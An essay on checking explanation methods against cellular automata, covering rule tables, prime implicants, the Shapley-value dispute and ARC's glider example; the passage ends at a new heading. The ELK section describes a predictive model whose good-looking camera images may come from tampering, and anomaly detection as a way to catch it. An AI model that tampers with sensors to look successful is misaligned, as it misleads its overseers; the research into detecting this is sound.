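# Testing explanation methods on cellular automata with known local rules

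## Cellular automata, and what it means to know the right explanation

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all update at once by the same local rule. The rule is a lookup table that gives a cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its neighbours. Together, these cells form the neighbourhood. Stanisław Ulam and John von Neumann began the study of these systems in the 1940s, and physicists and biologists have since used them as small models of processes in which many simple parts interact.

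Machine learning researchers also use cellular automata to test methods for explaining why a model gave a certain output, or why two measurements rise and fall together. They can seldom check the explanations these methods produce. A method may highlight the ear in a photograph that a classifier labelled "dog", but nobody has an independent record of whether the ear mattered. An automaton provides such a record, because whoever runs it already knows the rule, and the rule and the starting grid together determine every later state.

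### Elementary rules and their numbers

In an elementary cellular automaton, the grid is a single row of cells, each either 0 or 1. The rule sets each cell's next value based on the current values of that cell and its two nearest neighbours. Three cells can form 2³ = 8 patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Pita (2026), in *How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata*, counts 88 distinct rules when those that differ only by mirroring, swapping 0 with 1, or both are treated as the same.

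The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the standard numbering in 1983. List the eight patterns from 111 down to 000, write the output beside each, and read the outputs as a binary number. Rule 30 looks like this:

| Left, centre, right | Next state of the centre cell | Place value |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 128 |
| 110 | 0 | 64 |
| 101 | 0 | 32 |
| 100 | 1 | 16 |
| 011 | 1 | 8 |
| 010 | 1 | 4 |
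| 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs read 00011110, and 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30.

To update a row by hand, slide a window three cells wide along it and look up each pattern. Take a row with one live cell (a cell in state 1), with zeros stretching away on both sides. The cell just left of the live one has the neighbourhood 001, so it becomes 1. The live cell has 010 and stays 1. The cell to its right has 100 and becomes 1. Everywhere else the window shows 000, and nothing changes. Three updates give:

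```
step 0    0 0 0 1 0 0 0
step 1    0 0 1 1 1 0 0
step 2    0 1 1 0 0 1 0
step 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

The whole table also fits into one formula: next state = left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is.

### The Game of Life and the glider

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway devised in 1970, runs on a two-dimensional grid of live and dead cells. A cell's next state depends on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbours are live. A cell with exactly two live neighbours keeps its state, a cell with exactly three is live at the next step, and any other cell is dead at the next step. A table of the rule has 2⁹ = 512 rows, one for each way of filling a three-by-three block with live and dead cells.

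The best-known pattern in the game is the glider, a group of five live cells. Here O marks a live cell:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

In the first update, the top cell and the leftmost cell of the bottom row die because each has only one live neighbour. Two dead cells with three live neighbours each come alive, one at the left edge and one underneath. After four updates the original shape is back, one cell down and one cell to the right. The cells themselves stay in place and only switch on or off, and the rule table has no entry for "glider". The glider is a regularity that people noticed in the runs, and it is often the most useful thing to mention when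 explaining why a distant cell came alive.

### What a known rule leaves open

Conway wanted a rule whose consequences would be hard to foresee. *The Game of Life, Part I* (Gardner, 1970) describes his long search for one under which some patterns would seem to grow forever, with no easy proof that they did, and some small patterns would change for a long time before settling. Life, the rule he chose, has both properties. One five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, releases six gliders before settling after 1,103 steps. Life can also imitate any computer program, so no general procedure can decide whether a given start will ever produce a given pattern.

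Rule 30, whose table has eight rows, illustrates the same point. When it starts from a single live cell, the sequence of states of the centre cell looks random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this sequence: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether 0 and 1 are equally common in the long run, and whether the nth entry can be found with substantially less computation than n steps. A billion computed entries showed no repetition, and 500,025,038 of them were ones, but these results don't settle the first two questions. As a caution, Wolfram describes a different automaton, with four states per cell, whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then holds one value for at least a million.

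Progress on the first question has been slow. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns of the rule 30 pattern can both become periodic. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, then proved that no column settles permanently on one value if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of live cells. Whether a column can settle into a longer repeating cycle remains open. Condrey's paper helps show why this is hard by comparing rule 30 with rule 90, whose formula is left XOR right. If rule 90 starts from 1 0 1, we can tell without running it that the centre cell will stay at 0 forever, because the pattern is symmetrical and the XOR of two equal neighbours is 0. Rule 30 replaces right with (centre OR right), which breaks the symmetry, and the centre cell becomes 1 at step 3.

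We can tell from a cellular automaton's rule how far influence can travel, even if we don't know what the automaton will do. Gilpin (2021), in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, notes that the size of the neighbourhood limits how fast information spreads. In an elementary automaton, a cell depends on three cells one step back, five cells two steps back, and 2*t* + 1 cells *t* steps back. In Life, the region is a square with sides of 2*t* + 1 cells, so ten steps back it holds 441 cells.

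This region is an outer bound, and the actual influence may be smaller and lopsided. Under rule 30, flipping the left neighbour always flips the result. Therefore, as Condrey shows, if two starting rows differ at a cell *n* places left of the centre and agree everywhere to the right of it, the difference reaches the centre at exactly step *n*. Flipping the right neighbour changes the result only when the centre cell is 0, so a difference travelling leftwards can die out.

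The bound limits which cells can be correlated. Suppose the starting cells are independent coin flips. After *t* steps, two cells of an elementary automaton that are more than 2*t* places apart have no starting cell in common, so they cannot be correlated. Closer cells may be correlated, but we can't tell from the bound alone what would produce the correlation.

The work needed to get an exact answer grows quickly with the number of steps. Computing one cell at step *n* directly, from a single starting row, means filling in 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*² cells. A complete table for all starting rows, which is what "the rule for *t* steps" would mean, has 2^(2*t*+1) entries for an elementary automaton, or about two million at ten steps. For Life it has 512 entries at one step, 33.5 million at two and more than 500 trillion at three. The right answer exists for long runs as surely as for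 a single update, but someone has to compute it rather than simply look it up.

### Three kinds of explanation

People who ask for an explanation of an automaton, or of a network trained on one, may want quite different things.

An attribution method scores each input by how much it mattered to an output. In rule 30, the neighbourhood 010 gives the output 1. Flipping either the left or the centre cell alone changes the output, but flipping the right cell doesn't, so a good method should score the left and centre cells higher than the right cell. Prime implicants, the smallest sets of input values that fix an output whatever the other inputs are, make the idea of which inputs matter exact.

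Explaining a correlation means giving a reason why two events occur together more often than they would by chance. For example, two cells in Life that are ten places apart on a diagonal might tend to come alive forty steps apart, and a stream of gliders from one to the other would explain why. Running the rule forward would reproduce the correlation without giving a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has built a thought experiment on a case of this kind.

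Internal inspection applies only once there is a network. It involves examining the weights and the activity of the units to try to work out the steps the network takes from input to output.

### Two kinds of ground truth

Suppose a neural network is trained to predict each frame from the one before it. The rule that generated the frames is the ground truth about the data, while what the trained network computes is the ground truth about the model. Training pushes the network's computation towards the rule, but the two can still be very different when training ends.

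A network can fail to learn a rule even when it has the capacity to represent it. Gilpin proved that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, can represent any cellular automaton exactly. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, built a convolutional network with 25 weights and set them by hand so that it predicted Life's next step perfectly. They then trained 64 copies of the same architecture, each starting from random weights, on a million random boards each. Only three copies (about 4.7 per cent) learned the rule. Larger networks did better, and Gilpin's much larger ones learned every rule they were trained on, but a researcher still can't assume from the architecture and training data that a network has learned the rule.

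Some of the networks that Springer and Kenyon trained ended up predicting that every cell would be dead, whatever the board. This failure is less obvious than it sounds because the prediction is often right. Of the 512 rows in the Life table, 372 lead to a dead cell, so it is right for 73 per cent of neighbourhoods. On boards like those used in training, where the share of live cells was spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, it is right for about 86 per cent of cells away from the edges.

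A correct attribution map of this network is blank, because no input affects the output. A map that highlights the nine cells of the neighbourhood agrees with the rule of Life but is wrong about the network. An experimenter who grades maps only against the rule would therefore score the wrong map above the correct one. When a map disagrees with the rule, the method may have misdescribed the network, or it may have correctly described a network that never learned the rule, and we can't tell which from the map.

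Accuracy on held-out data helps show whether a network has learned the rule, but only for the neighbourhoods that appear in the data. On a Life board where nothing changes any more, a network that copies its input scores 100 per cent without having learned anything about births or deaths. A faithful map of that network would highlight only the centre cell. Gilpin avoided this problem by training on random images in which all 512 neighbourhoods were equally likely, and pointed out that an arbitrary rule left no alternative, because any row of the table may have either output and a network cannot infer a row missing from its training data.

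Small networks allow a better check. If the network receives only a three-by-three block when it predicts a cell, the experimenter can feed it all 512 blocks and compare its outputs with the table. If they all match, the network computes the same input-output relation as the rule, and any error in a map about which inputs the output depends on counts against the map. With a wider field of view, the check is incomplete because the network may respond to cells that the rule doesn't use.

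Even when a network matches the rule completely, the match doesn't show how the network computes it. Gilpin describes several ways to build the same automaton into a network. One compares the input with a separate template for each possible neighbourhood. Another narrows the possibilities down layer by layer, like a search through a tree. For Life, there is also a design that reads the centre cell and counts its live neighbours. All of these designs give identical outputs on every board. The absence of a neighbour-counter in a network that plays Life perfectly is therefore not evidence that it has the rule wrong, and a researcher who reports a counter because the rule involves counting may be describing the rule instead of the network.

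## What the rule table says about which cells matter

Rule 30 is easy to explain at the neighbourhood 010, where the output is 1 and only the left and centre cells matter. If the right cell is also live, giving 011, the output is still 1, but it is much less clear how to divide the credit among the cells. Three standard methods give three different answers, even though the whole function is known and fits in eight rows.

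### Finding the prime implicants

A prime implicant specifies only the inputs needed to determine the output, with the rest written as the wildcard #. To find a rule's prime implicants, we take the rows with the same output and merge any two that differ in a single cell, putting # in that cell. We then merge the results in the same way until no more merges are possible.

In rule 30, the rows 100, 011, 010 and 001 give 1. The rows 011 and 010 merge into 01#, and 011 and 001 merge into 0#1. These two can't merge further because their wildcards are in different places. The row 100 has no partner, since the three rows one flip away from it (000, 110 and 101) all give 0. Treating the other four rows in the same way completes the list:

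| Output 1 | Output 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 1 # | 1 1 # |
| 0 # 1 | 1 # 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

If the left cell is dead, the rule produces a 1 when at least one of the other two cells is live. If the left cell is live, it produces a 1 only if both of the others are dead.

The procedure also works for the Game of Life, where it turns the 512 rows into 330 prime implicants. Seventy of these are the possible sets of four live neighbours, any of which is enough to make a cell dead at the next step, whatever the other five cells in the block are.

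### Three methods on one neighbourhood

Write L, C and R for the left, centre and right cells, and take L = 0, C = 1, R = 1.

The simplest method flips one cell at a time and checks whether the output changes. Flipping L gives 111, whose output is 0. Flipping C gives 001 and flipping R gives 010, and both still output 1, so only L matters by this test.

Two prime implicants match the row, 01# and 0#1. Both include L = 0, which is enough to determine the output when combined with either C = 1 or R = 1.

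Shapley values give each cell a number. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the 1950s as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the cells are the members. For any set *S* of cells, let *v*(*S*) be the average output when the cells in *S* keep their actual values and fair coin flips decide the rest. With *n* cells in all, the score of cell *i* is

```
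score(i) = sum over all sets S that leave out i of

           |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!
           -------------------  ×  [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]
                   n!
```

where |*S*| is the number of cells in *S*. There is an easier way to compute the same thing. Reveal the cells one after another, note how far each one moves the average output, and repeat for every possible order. A cell's score is its average movement.

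For 011, the average output is 1/2 before we reveal anything. Revealing L = 0 alone raises it to 3/4, because three of the four rows that start with 0 give 1. Revealing C alone, R alone, or C and R together leaves it at 1/2. Once L and either of the others are known, it is 1. The six orders therefore give:

| Order of revealing | Movement due to L | Due to C | Due to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, C, R | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
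| L, R, C | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| C, L, R | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| C, R, L | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| R, L, C | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| R, C, L | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5/12** | **1/24** | **1/24** |

The scores add up to 1/2, the gap between the actual output and the average one.

All three results are correct. A flip test shows whether the output changes when we flip one cell and keep the others the same. Flipping only C or only R doesn't change the output, because the other cell is enough to maintain it. Prime implicants show which cells are enough to determine the output. Shapley values show how much we learn about the output from each cell, averaged over what we might already know. We learn something from C only if we know L and don't yet know R.

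Back-up causes can make the flip test fail completely. A Life cell with five live neighbours will be dead at the next step. Flipping any one of the nine cells in its block leaves it with at least four live neighbours, so it will still be dead, and no cell counts as mattering under the test. Gradient-based attribution, which measures the effect of a very small change to each input, can have a similar problem.

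People who use attribution methods on real models know this trouble as the disagreement problem. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides small networks, built by hand to known specifications, for comparing these methods. It gives the scores a method should produce for networks that compute AND or OR, but not for networks that compute an arbitrary Boolean formula, even though the formula is known. Rule 30 is such a formula. Its table gives the correct outputs, but it can serve as ground truth for importance only after someone defines "importance".

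### Rule 90 and the limits of correlation

In rule 90, where the next state is L XOR R, these three methods agree. Flipping L always changes the output, and so does flipping R. The prime implicants are 0#0, 1#1, 0#1 and 1#0, which all include L and R and leave out C. When the output is 1, the Shapley values for L, C and R are 1/4, 0 and 1/4.

Correlation with the output doesn't show which cells matter. Suppose each cell is an independent fair coin flip. The output is then 1 half the time whether L is 0 or 1, because R is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who recorded millions of updates and looked for correlations would find that L and R do no better than C, and would discard the two cells that determine the output.

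Two of Rule 30's inputs, C and R, also affect the output without correlating with it. Flipping either one changes the output in half of the eight rows, but XOR with a random L removes any correlation. L itself does correlate with the output, which is 1 in three quarters of cases when L is 0 and in one quarter when L is 1.

A statistical method can still find rule 90's inputs if it looks at L and R jointly, since the pair fixes the output, but the search soon becomes large. After three steps of rule 90, a cell's state is the XOR of four cells in the starting row, and any three of them carry no information about it. After seven steps, it is the XOR of eight of the 15 cells within reach, and there are 6,435 ways to choose eight cells from 15. An experimenter who can set the starting row can find the eight much more easily by flipping each of the 15 cells in turn and seeing which flips change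 the result.

The absence of correlation also depends on each cell being equally likely to be live or dead. If each cell is live with probability 0.3, rule 90's output is 1 in 70 per cent of cases when L is live and in 30 per cent when L is dead. At a probability of 0.7 these figures swap. As the proportion of live cells rises, the correlation between L and the output goes from positive, through zero, to negative, although the rule stays the same. A correlation measured in an automaton therefore depends partly on how many cells were live.

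### The dispute over Shapley values

Shapley values matter beyond automata because SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution tools, approximates them. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. Its critics have argued against it largely by using small Boolean functions like the ones above.

Their complaint already applies to rule 30 at 010. The right cell, R, is a wildcard there, but its Shapley value is −1/24, compared with 1/3 for L and 5/24 for C. That value comes entirely from revealing the cells in the order L, R, C. Once we know that L is 0, the average output is 3/4. Learning that R is 0 lowers it to 1/2, because that rules out one of the two ways to get a 1. Learning that C is 1 then raises it to 1. A wildcard cell also gets a nonzero score in rows 001, 101 and 110, so this happens in half of rule 30's rows.

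Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call an input irrelevant to a particular output if it belongs to none of the smallest sufficient sets for that output. They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs. In 99.67 per cent of them, some irrelevant input got a non-zero score. In 61.72 per cent, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one by absolute score, and in 1.9 per cent, an irrelevant input had the largest score.

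These percentages count a function if even one of its 16 rows shows the problem. Of the million or so individual rows, about 10 per cent have the wrong ranking and about 0.16 per cent have an irrelevant input at the top. The worst failures are therefore rare, at least among functions this small. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of inputs from three upwards, there is a function for which an irrelevant input gets a non-zero score.

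One of the worst cases is the function that Marques-Silva and Huang use as their main example. It gives 1 only if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. At 0000 the output is 0. Flipping any one of the last three inputs changes the output, but flipping the first does not. Yet the first input scores 0.17 and the others about −0.12 each. This happens because a 1 is possible only when the first input is 0, so learning that it is 0 doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8.

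The first input plays no part in keeping the output at 0 or in changing it. For that reason, Marques-Silva and Huang reject the possible defence that its positive score indicates a push towards 1, away from the actual output of 0.

The critics answer other objections in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). One is that their examples are contrived, so the paper examines two decision trees from earlier publications, one for diagnosing a disease from symptoms and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 19.7 per cent of the possible cases for the first tree and 16.8 per cent for the second. Another objection is that the critics chose an unfavourable version of the Shapley value, since some versions compare each input with a fixed baseline instead of averaging over random values. Their answer to this is weaker because it relies on initial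 experiments, not reported in detail, in which baselines did worse.

I think the most fundamental objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so a mismatch between them is not an error.

The critics answer that they see no useful sense of "importance" in which an input with no role in a result deserves the top score. They also point out that earlier advocates of the method promised a score of zero for any input with no influence on a prediction.

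That promise holds only for an input that has no influence in any row, such as C in rule 90, whose Shapley value is always zero. In rule 30, R has no influence at 010 once the other two cells are fixed, but its Shapley value there is −1/24 because the averaging includes 000 and 100, where R does have influence. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) describes a score as the degree to which an input's value leans a classifier towards one answer or the other. By that definition, −1/24 is correct. It becomes misleading when someone takes it to mean that R helped to decide the output at 010, as some people do when they read attribution maps.

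Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, quote researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by pointing to its part in discoveries published in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. The critics reply that popularity can't establish rigour. They have a point, since most of those studies had no rule table to check the scores against.

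In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) instead argued in *The Explanation Game* for keeping Shapley's formula and replacing only the average output *v*(*S*), with a function that is 1 if the inputs in *S* are enough to fix the output and 0 if they are not. For rule 30 at 011, this gives 2/3 to L and 1/6 each to C and R. At 010 it gives 1/2 each to L and C and nothing to R, in line with the prime implicants. The new scores no longer show whether an input raises or lowers the output, and an input no longer gets credit for only making an output more likely.

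The choice of score can change which inputs rank highest. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs according to SHAP with the top five according to a tool for the new scores, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, but the digit result supports this much better than the iris result does.

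### Neighbouring cells and shared inputs

The methods above deal with one update at a time. In a running automaton, neighbouring cells update together and their neighbourhoods overlap. Pita uses prime implicants to work out when two such updates depend on the same information.

In a row of four cells, *a b c d*, the next state of *b* depends on *a*, *b* and *c*, and the next state of *c* depends on *b*, *c* and *d*, so the two updates share *b* and *c*. If the matching prime implicants chosen for the two updates fix a shared cell to different values, they can't occur side by side. Otherwise they form what Pita calls a tile. The updates are coupled if both prime implicants fix the same shared cell, and independent otherwise.

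Rule 18, for example, gives 1 only for 001 and 100. Its prime implicants for output 0 are 0#0, 1#1 and #1#. If *b* and *c* are both live, #1# applies to each of them, so each will be dead at the next step because it is live now. The two updates are independent because each is determined by the cell's own state.

In rule 30, every prime implicant fixes the left cell, so the update of *c* always uses its left neighbor, *b*. The updates of *b* and *c* can therefore be independent only if the update of *b* doesn't use *b*. The prime implicants that allow this, 0#1 and 1#1, both use *c*, so the update of *c* must not use *c* either. This is possible if *c* and *d* are both live, but then an equally general prime implicant, 01# or 11#, also applies and does use *c*. Whether the updates count as independent depends on which prime implicant we choose.

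Pita sorts all 16 settings of the four cells in this way, using the prime implicants with the most wildcards, and then checks the result against simulated runs:

| | Rule 18 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that always couple the two updates | 11 | 12 |
| Settings where it depends on the description | 0 | 4 |
| Settings that always leave them independent | 5 | 0 |
| Share of neighbouring pairs always independent, in a run | 26.1% | 0% |

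Runs of both rules look random, but those of rule 18 contain long stretches in which every other cell is dead and the cells between can be anything. Researchers had already found this pattern using computational mechanics, a family of methods for inferring structure from recorded runs. We can confirm it from the table. A cell between two dead cells becomes dead, since 000 and 010 both give 0. A dead cell between two others becomes their XOR. The pattern therefore persists through each update, shifted by one place, and inside it rule 18 behaves like rule 90.

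Pita reaches the same pattern by joining tiles end to end. In rule 18, 1#1 and #1# can alternate indefinitely, and the chain leaves every second cell unused by the updates on either side. Rule 30 has no such chain, and nobody has found a comparable regular background in its runs.

The independent pairs are less interesting than this may suggest, because most of them are in places where nothing is happening. In Pita's run of rule 18, 26.1 per cent of all pairs are independent, and pairs in which 0#0 sits beside 0#0 account for 25.4 of those percentage points. Under Pita's sorting, that combination occurs only when all four cells are dead.

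For a wider test, Pita ran each of the 88 distinct elementary rules for 200 steps from 50 random starting rows of 101 cells, and discarded the first 50 steps of each run. The number of settings that always leave two updates independent, counted from the rule table, had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of independent pairs in the runs. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical orderings.) Other quantities computed from the table, such as the total number of wildcards, had correlations of at most 0.71.

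Part of the 0.89 correlation is built in, because Pita measures independence in a run by looking up each group of four cells in the same list of 16 settings that supplied the count. If all 16 settings were equally common in every run, the correlation would be perfect whatever the list contained. For 22 of the rules the count is zero, so the share must be zero too, and for another nine the count is 16, so the share must be 100 per cent. The result shows that how often each setting occurs doesn't vary enough to upset the ordering of the rules, but not that the count predicts a separately defined kind of structure.

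Individual rules can differ greatly from the trend. Rules 8, 128, 136 and 164 each have at least two settings that guarantee independence, but those settings never occur in their runs after the discarded steps. Rules 57 and 156 each have only one such setting, yet it accounts for more than 30 per cent of their pairs. Pita therefore treats the table as showing what a rule permits, and leaves open why the permitted settings occur so much more often under some rules than others.

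The paper states several other limits. Independence in the paper's sense doesn't rule out statistical dependence between two cells or influence at later steps. The count doesn't distinguish rules with simple behaviour from rules with chaotic or complex behaviour. The analysis covers one row at a time, so it misses patterns in time, such as the background of rule 54, which repeats every two steps. It also covers only elementary automata. The method can't yet be applied to the Game of Life or its gliders, because tiles on a two-dimensional grid would have to fit together in both directions at once, a problem that Pita leaves to future work.

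## Explaining a correlation between two distant cells: the glider example

A correlation between distant cells, unlike one between neighbours, has to build up over many steps, far too many to cover with a rule table. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), worked through such a case in ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (1 December 2022). His argument uses illustrative numbers, and he didn't record any sensors or train any model.

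### Two sensors and a model

In this example, observers watch a Game of Life grid through two sensors, A and B. Each sensor sits on one cell and fires whenever that cell is live. B is 25 cells below and 25 cells to the right of A. The observers see only the sensors' two strings of bits, and they don't know the rule.

Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of steps. If they fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001 per cent of steps. In the example this happens on 0.01 per cent of steps, a hundred times as often, so B fires 100 steps after one in ten of A's firings. ARC calls each such pair of firings an A-B pattern.

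We know that a glider could cause this correlation, because it moves one cell diagonally every four steps and so takes exactly 100 steps to get from A to B. The observers can only guess that some object travels between the sensors. They call it a "glider" without knowing that it consists of five live cells.

They then train a generative model on their records. The model turns a string of random bits into a pair of sensor readings, and training makes it likely to produce readings like the real ones. The trained model reproduces the excess of A-B patterns. ARC supposes that it does this by simulating Life. It uses the random bits to fill a large grid in which 10 per cent of cells are live, runs the grid for 1,000 steps, and outputs the states of two cells.

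That supposition makes the ground truth about the model the same as the ground truth about the data. A much cruder model could match the same frequencies by firing A at random and then firing B 100 steps later in a tenth of cases. It would contain no glider, and a correct explanation of its output wouldn't mention one. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a companion post from the week before, makes a similar point about models that predict camera images of a diamond. One model might treat the diamond as a basic object that stays put, while another might reach the same prediction by working out the diamond's stability from atoms and photons.

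ARC's interest in gliders comes from a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK; Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes for AI systems. Suppose a model predicts what cameras will show after various actions. Some actions lead to good-looking images because things went well, and others because somebody tampered with the cameras. ARC wants to tell these cases apart using the model's internals. In the Life example, a glider that crosses both sensors stands for things going well, and two sensor firings that only look as if a glider caused them stand for tampering.

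### Starting from independence

ARC tries to explain the A-B patterns with a heuristic argument, an estimate that treats quantities as independent until someone gives a specific reason for a correlation. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the default step. If we know the averages of X and Y but not how they are related, we estimate the average of XY as the product of those averages.

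Their main illustration is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. About one in ln N of the numbers up to a large N is prime (ln is the natural logarithm). If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for pairs that differ by 1, but that estimate is far too high because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, parity raises the estimate instead, because when x is odd, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. It remains open to revision because nobody has ruled out a further reason to correct it.

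The observers could instead run the model many times and count. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that sampling often gives a more trustworthy frequency than a heuristic argument, because it can't leave out a key consideration. They object that it doesn't show why the frequency is what it is. Sampling would give the same answer even if someone scrambled a circuit until nobody could follow its workings. They can't formally define the difference between an estimate and an explanation, but it is easy to see here, because sampling would only return the 0.01 per cent that the observers started with.

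### How many cells should be live?

The simplest heuristic argument about the model treats every cell as independent of every other at each step, and keeps track of a single number, the probability *p* that a cell is live. Write *q* for 1 − *p*. There are 28 ways to choose two of a cell's eight neighbours and 56 ways to choose three, so exactly two are live with probability 28*p*²*q*⁶ and exactly three with probability 56*p*³*q*⁵. A live cell survives in both cases, and a dead cell comes alive only with three. The probability at the next step is therefore

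```
p' = p (28 p² q⁶ + 56 p³ q⁵) + q · 56 p³ q⁵
```

Starting from 10 per cent, the formula gives:

| Step | Estimated share of live cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.003% |
| 4 | about 2 in a trillion |

ARC gives rounder figures of 5 and 0.75 per cent for steps 1 and 2. The estimate is exact for step 1, because the starting cells are independent, but too low after that. Two cells side by side depend on blocks that share six of their nine cells, so live cells come in clumps, and a cell with one live neighbour is more likely than average to have others. Christiano and colleagues show the same kind of error in a circuit with three random inputs. Treating its gates as independent gives a 47 per cent chance that the output is 1, but the true figure is 25 per cent, because two of the gates share an input.

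In Life the error soon becomes very large. ARC points out that the estimate ignores "ash", the stable debris that most runs leave behind. In *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, Cornu and Hilhorst (2018) measured the amount of ash by running Life on grids of up to 512 × 512 cells with opposite edges joined. From random starts in which 30 per cent of cells were live, the share of live cells settled at 2.87 per cent. For the same starting share, the formula's estimate is too high rather than too low, rising to 37 per cent and staying there.

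These measurements also show that ARC's sensor readings are far from those of a real grid. If two unrelated sensors each saw a live cell 2.87 per cent of the time, they would produce A-B patterns by coincidence on 0.08 per cent of steps, eight times the total in the example. A sensor on an unchanging block of ash would fire at every step. Building the example would require a different signal, such as a cell that comes alive only briefly.

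ARC leaves the errors in place because they don't affect the next point. An argument that describes each step by one number cannot represent a relation between two cells. It estimates the chance of an A-B pattern by multiplying A's chance of firing by B's, so it predicts no correlation between them and leaves the hundredfold excess unexplained.

### Adding the glider

The improved argument adds one specific chain of events:

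1. The starting grid happens to contain the five cells of a glider, with a probability of about 0.004 per cent per cell of the grid.
2. The cells in the glider's path are empty. The formula above makes this likely, since it predicts an almost empty grid after three steps.
3. If the glider is on the line through A and B, the rule of Life takes it across A and then, 100 steps later, across B.

ARC concludes that A-B patterns should occur on about 0.004 per cent of steps. This is 40 times the rate expected under independence, but less than half the 0.01 per cent in the example.

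The post doesn't derive the 0.004 per cent, but a simple count produces it. Five particular cells are all live with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. A glider heading towards B can start in any of its four shapes, each with five live cells, so the total is four times that, or 0.004 per cent.

This count leaves out two corrections that nearly cancel. First, the cells around the glider must also be dead. Requiring this of the other 20 cells in the five-by-five block around it multiplies the probability by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Second, the figure is a rate per cell of the grid, but ARC uses it as a rate per step without converting it. At any given step, a glider can cover sensor A with any of its five live cells, in any of its four shapes. Each of these 20 possible gliders traces back to a different starting pattern, so the rate per step is five times the rate per cell. Together, the two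 corrections give 0.1⁵ × 20 × 0.12, or about 0.0024 per cent.

Neither figure is a good prediction for a real grid. ARC notes that gliders also form later in a run, which would raise the rate, and that ash blocks some of them, which would lower it. The added term gives a reason for the correlation, which is that the same five starting cells lead to both firings.

### Did a glider cause this particular pattern?

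The observers now want to decide whether a glider caused a particular A-B pattern. ARC calls this asking whether the argument "captures" the instance.

In the simple case, the argument has the form "often X and Y happen, and then there is an A-B pattern", where X is the appearance of the five cells and Y is a clear path. To test a new pattern, we look at the grid the model simulated on that occasion. If X and Y both happened, the argument captures the pattern.

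Suppose one glider crosses A at step 300 and breaks up on debris at step 340, and an unrelated glider reaches B at step 400. The sensors give the same readings as they would if a single glider had travelled from A to B. The check distinguishes the two cases because the first glider's path wasn't clear and the second never crossed A.

ARC admits that most arguments don't come as a list of events to check, and that it isn't obvious whether "capture" can be defined for heuristic arguments in general. ARC is "tentatively optimistic" and suggests that a definition should be possible at least for cumulant propagation, Christiano and colleagues' method for estimating the average output of a circuit. Cumulants measure how far quantities vary together. For two quantities the cumulant is the covariance, and for larger groups it is the part of their relationship that smaller groups don't account for.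 In this method, an argument is a list of the cumulants to track through the circuit, and the method sets all the others to zero.

The method can give impossible answers. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z be 0.9. If the method doesn't track the covariance of X with Z, it sets that covariance to zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, even though a square can't have a negative average. Setting the missing covariance to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 fixes this example, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient fix that works in general. They also listed six properties that a good estimator should have, and knew of no estimator with all six.

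Two years later, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) continued the search for a further property that would narrow down what a reasonable estimator is, but found problems with every candidate. It also offers a more formal definition of capture. Suppose the estimator correctly concludes from a set of arguments that a model's average error on its training data is low. The estimator then uses the same arguments to estimate the model's error on one new input. If the actual error is low but the estimate is high, the reasons for the model's low training error don't explain its success on the new input. The definition is clear enough, but nobody can apply it without the estimator.

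### When several things cause the same pattern

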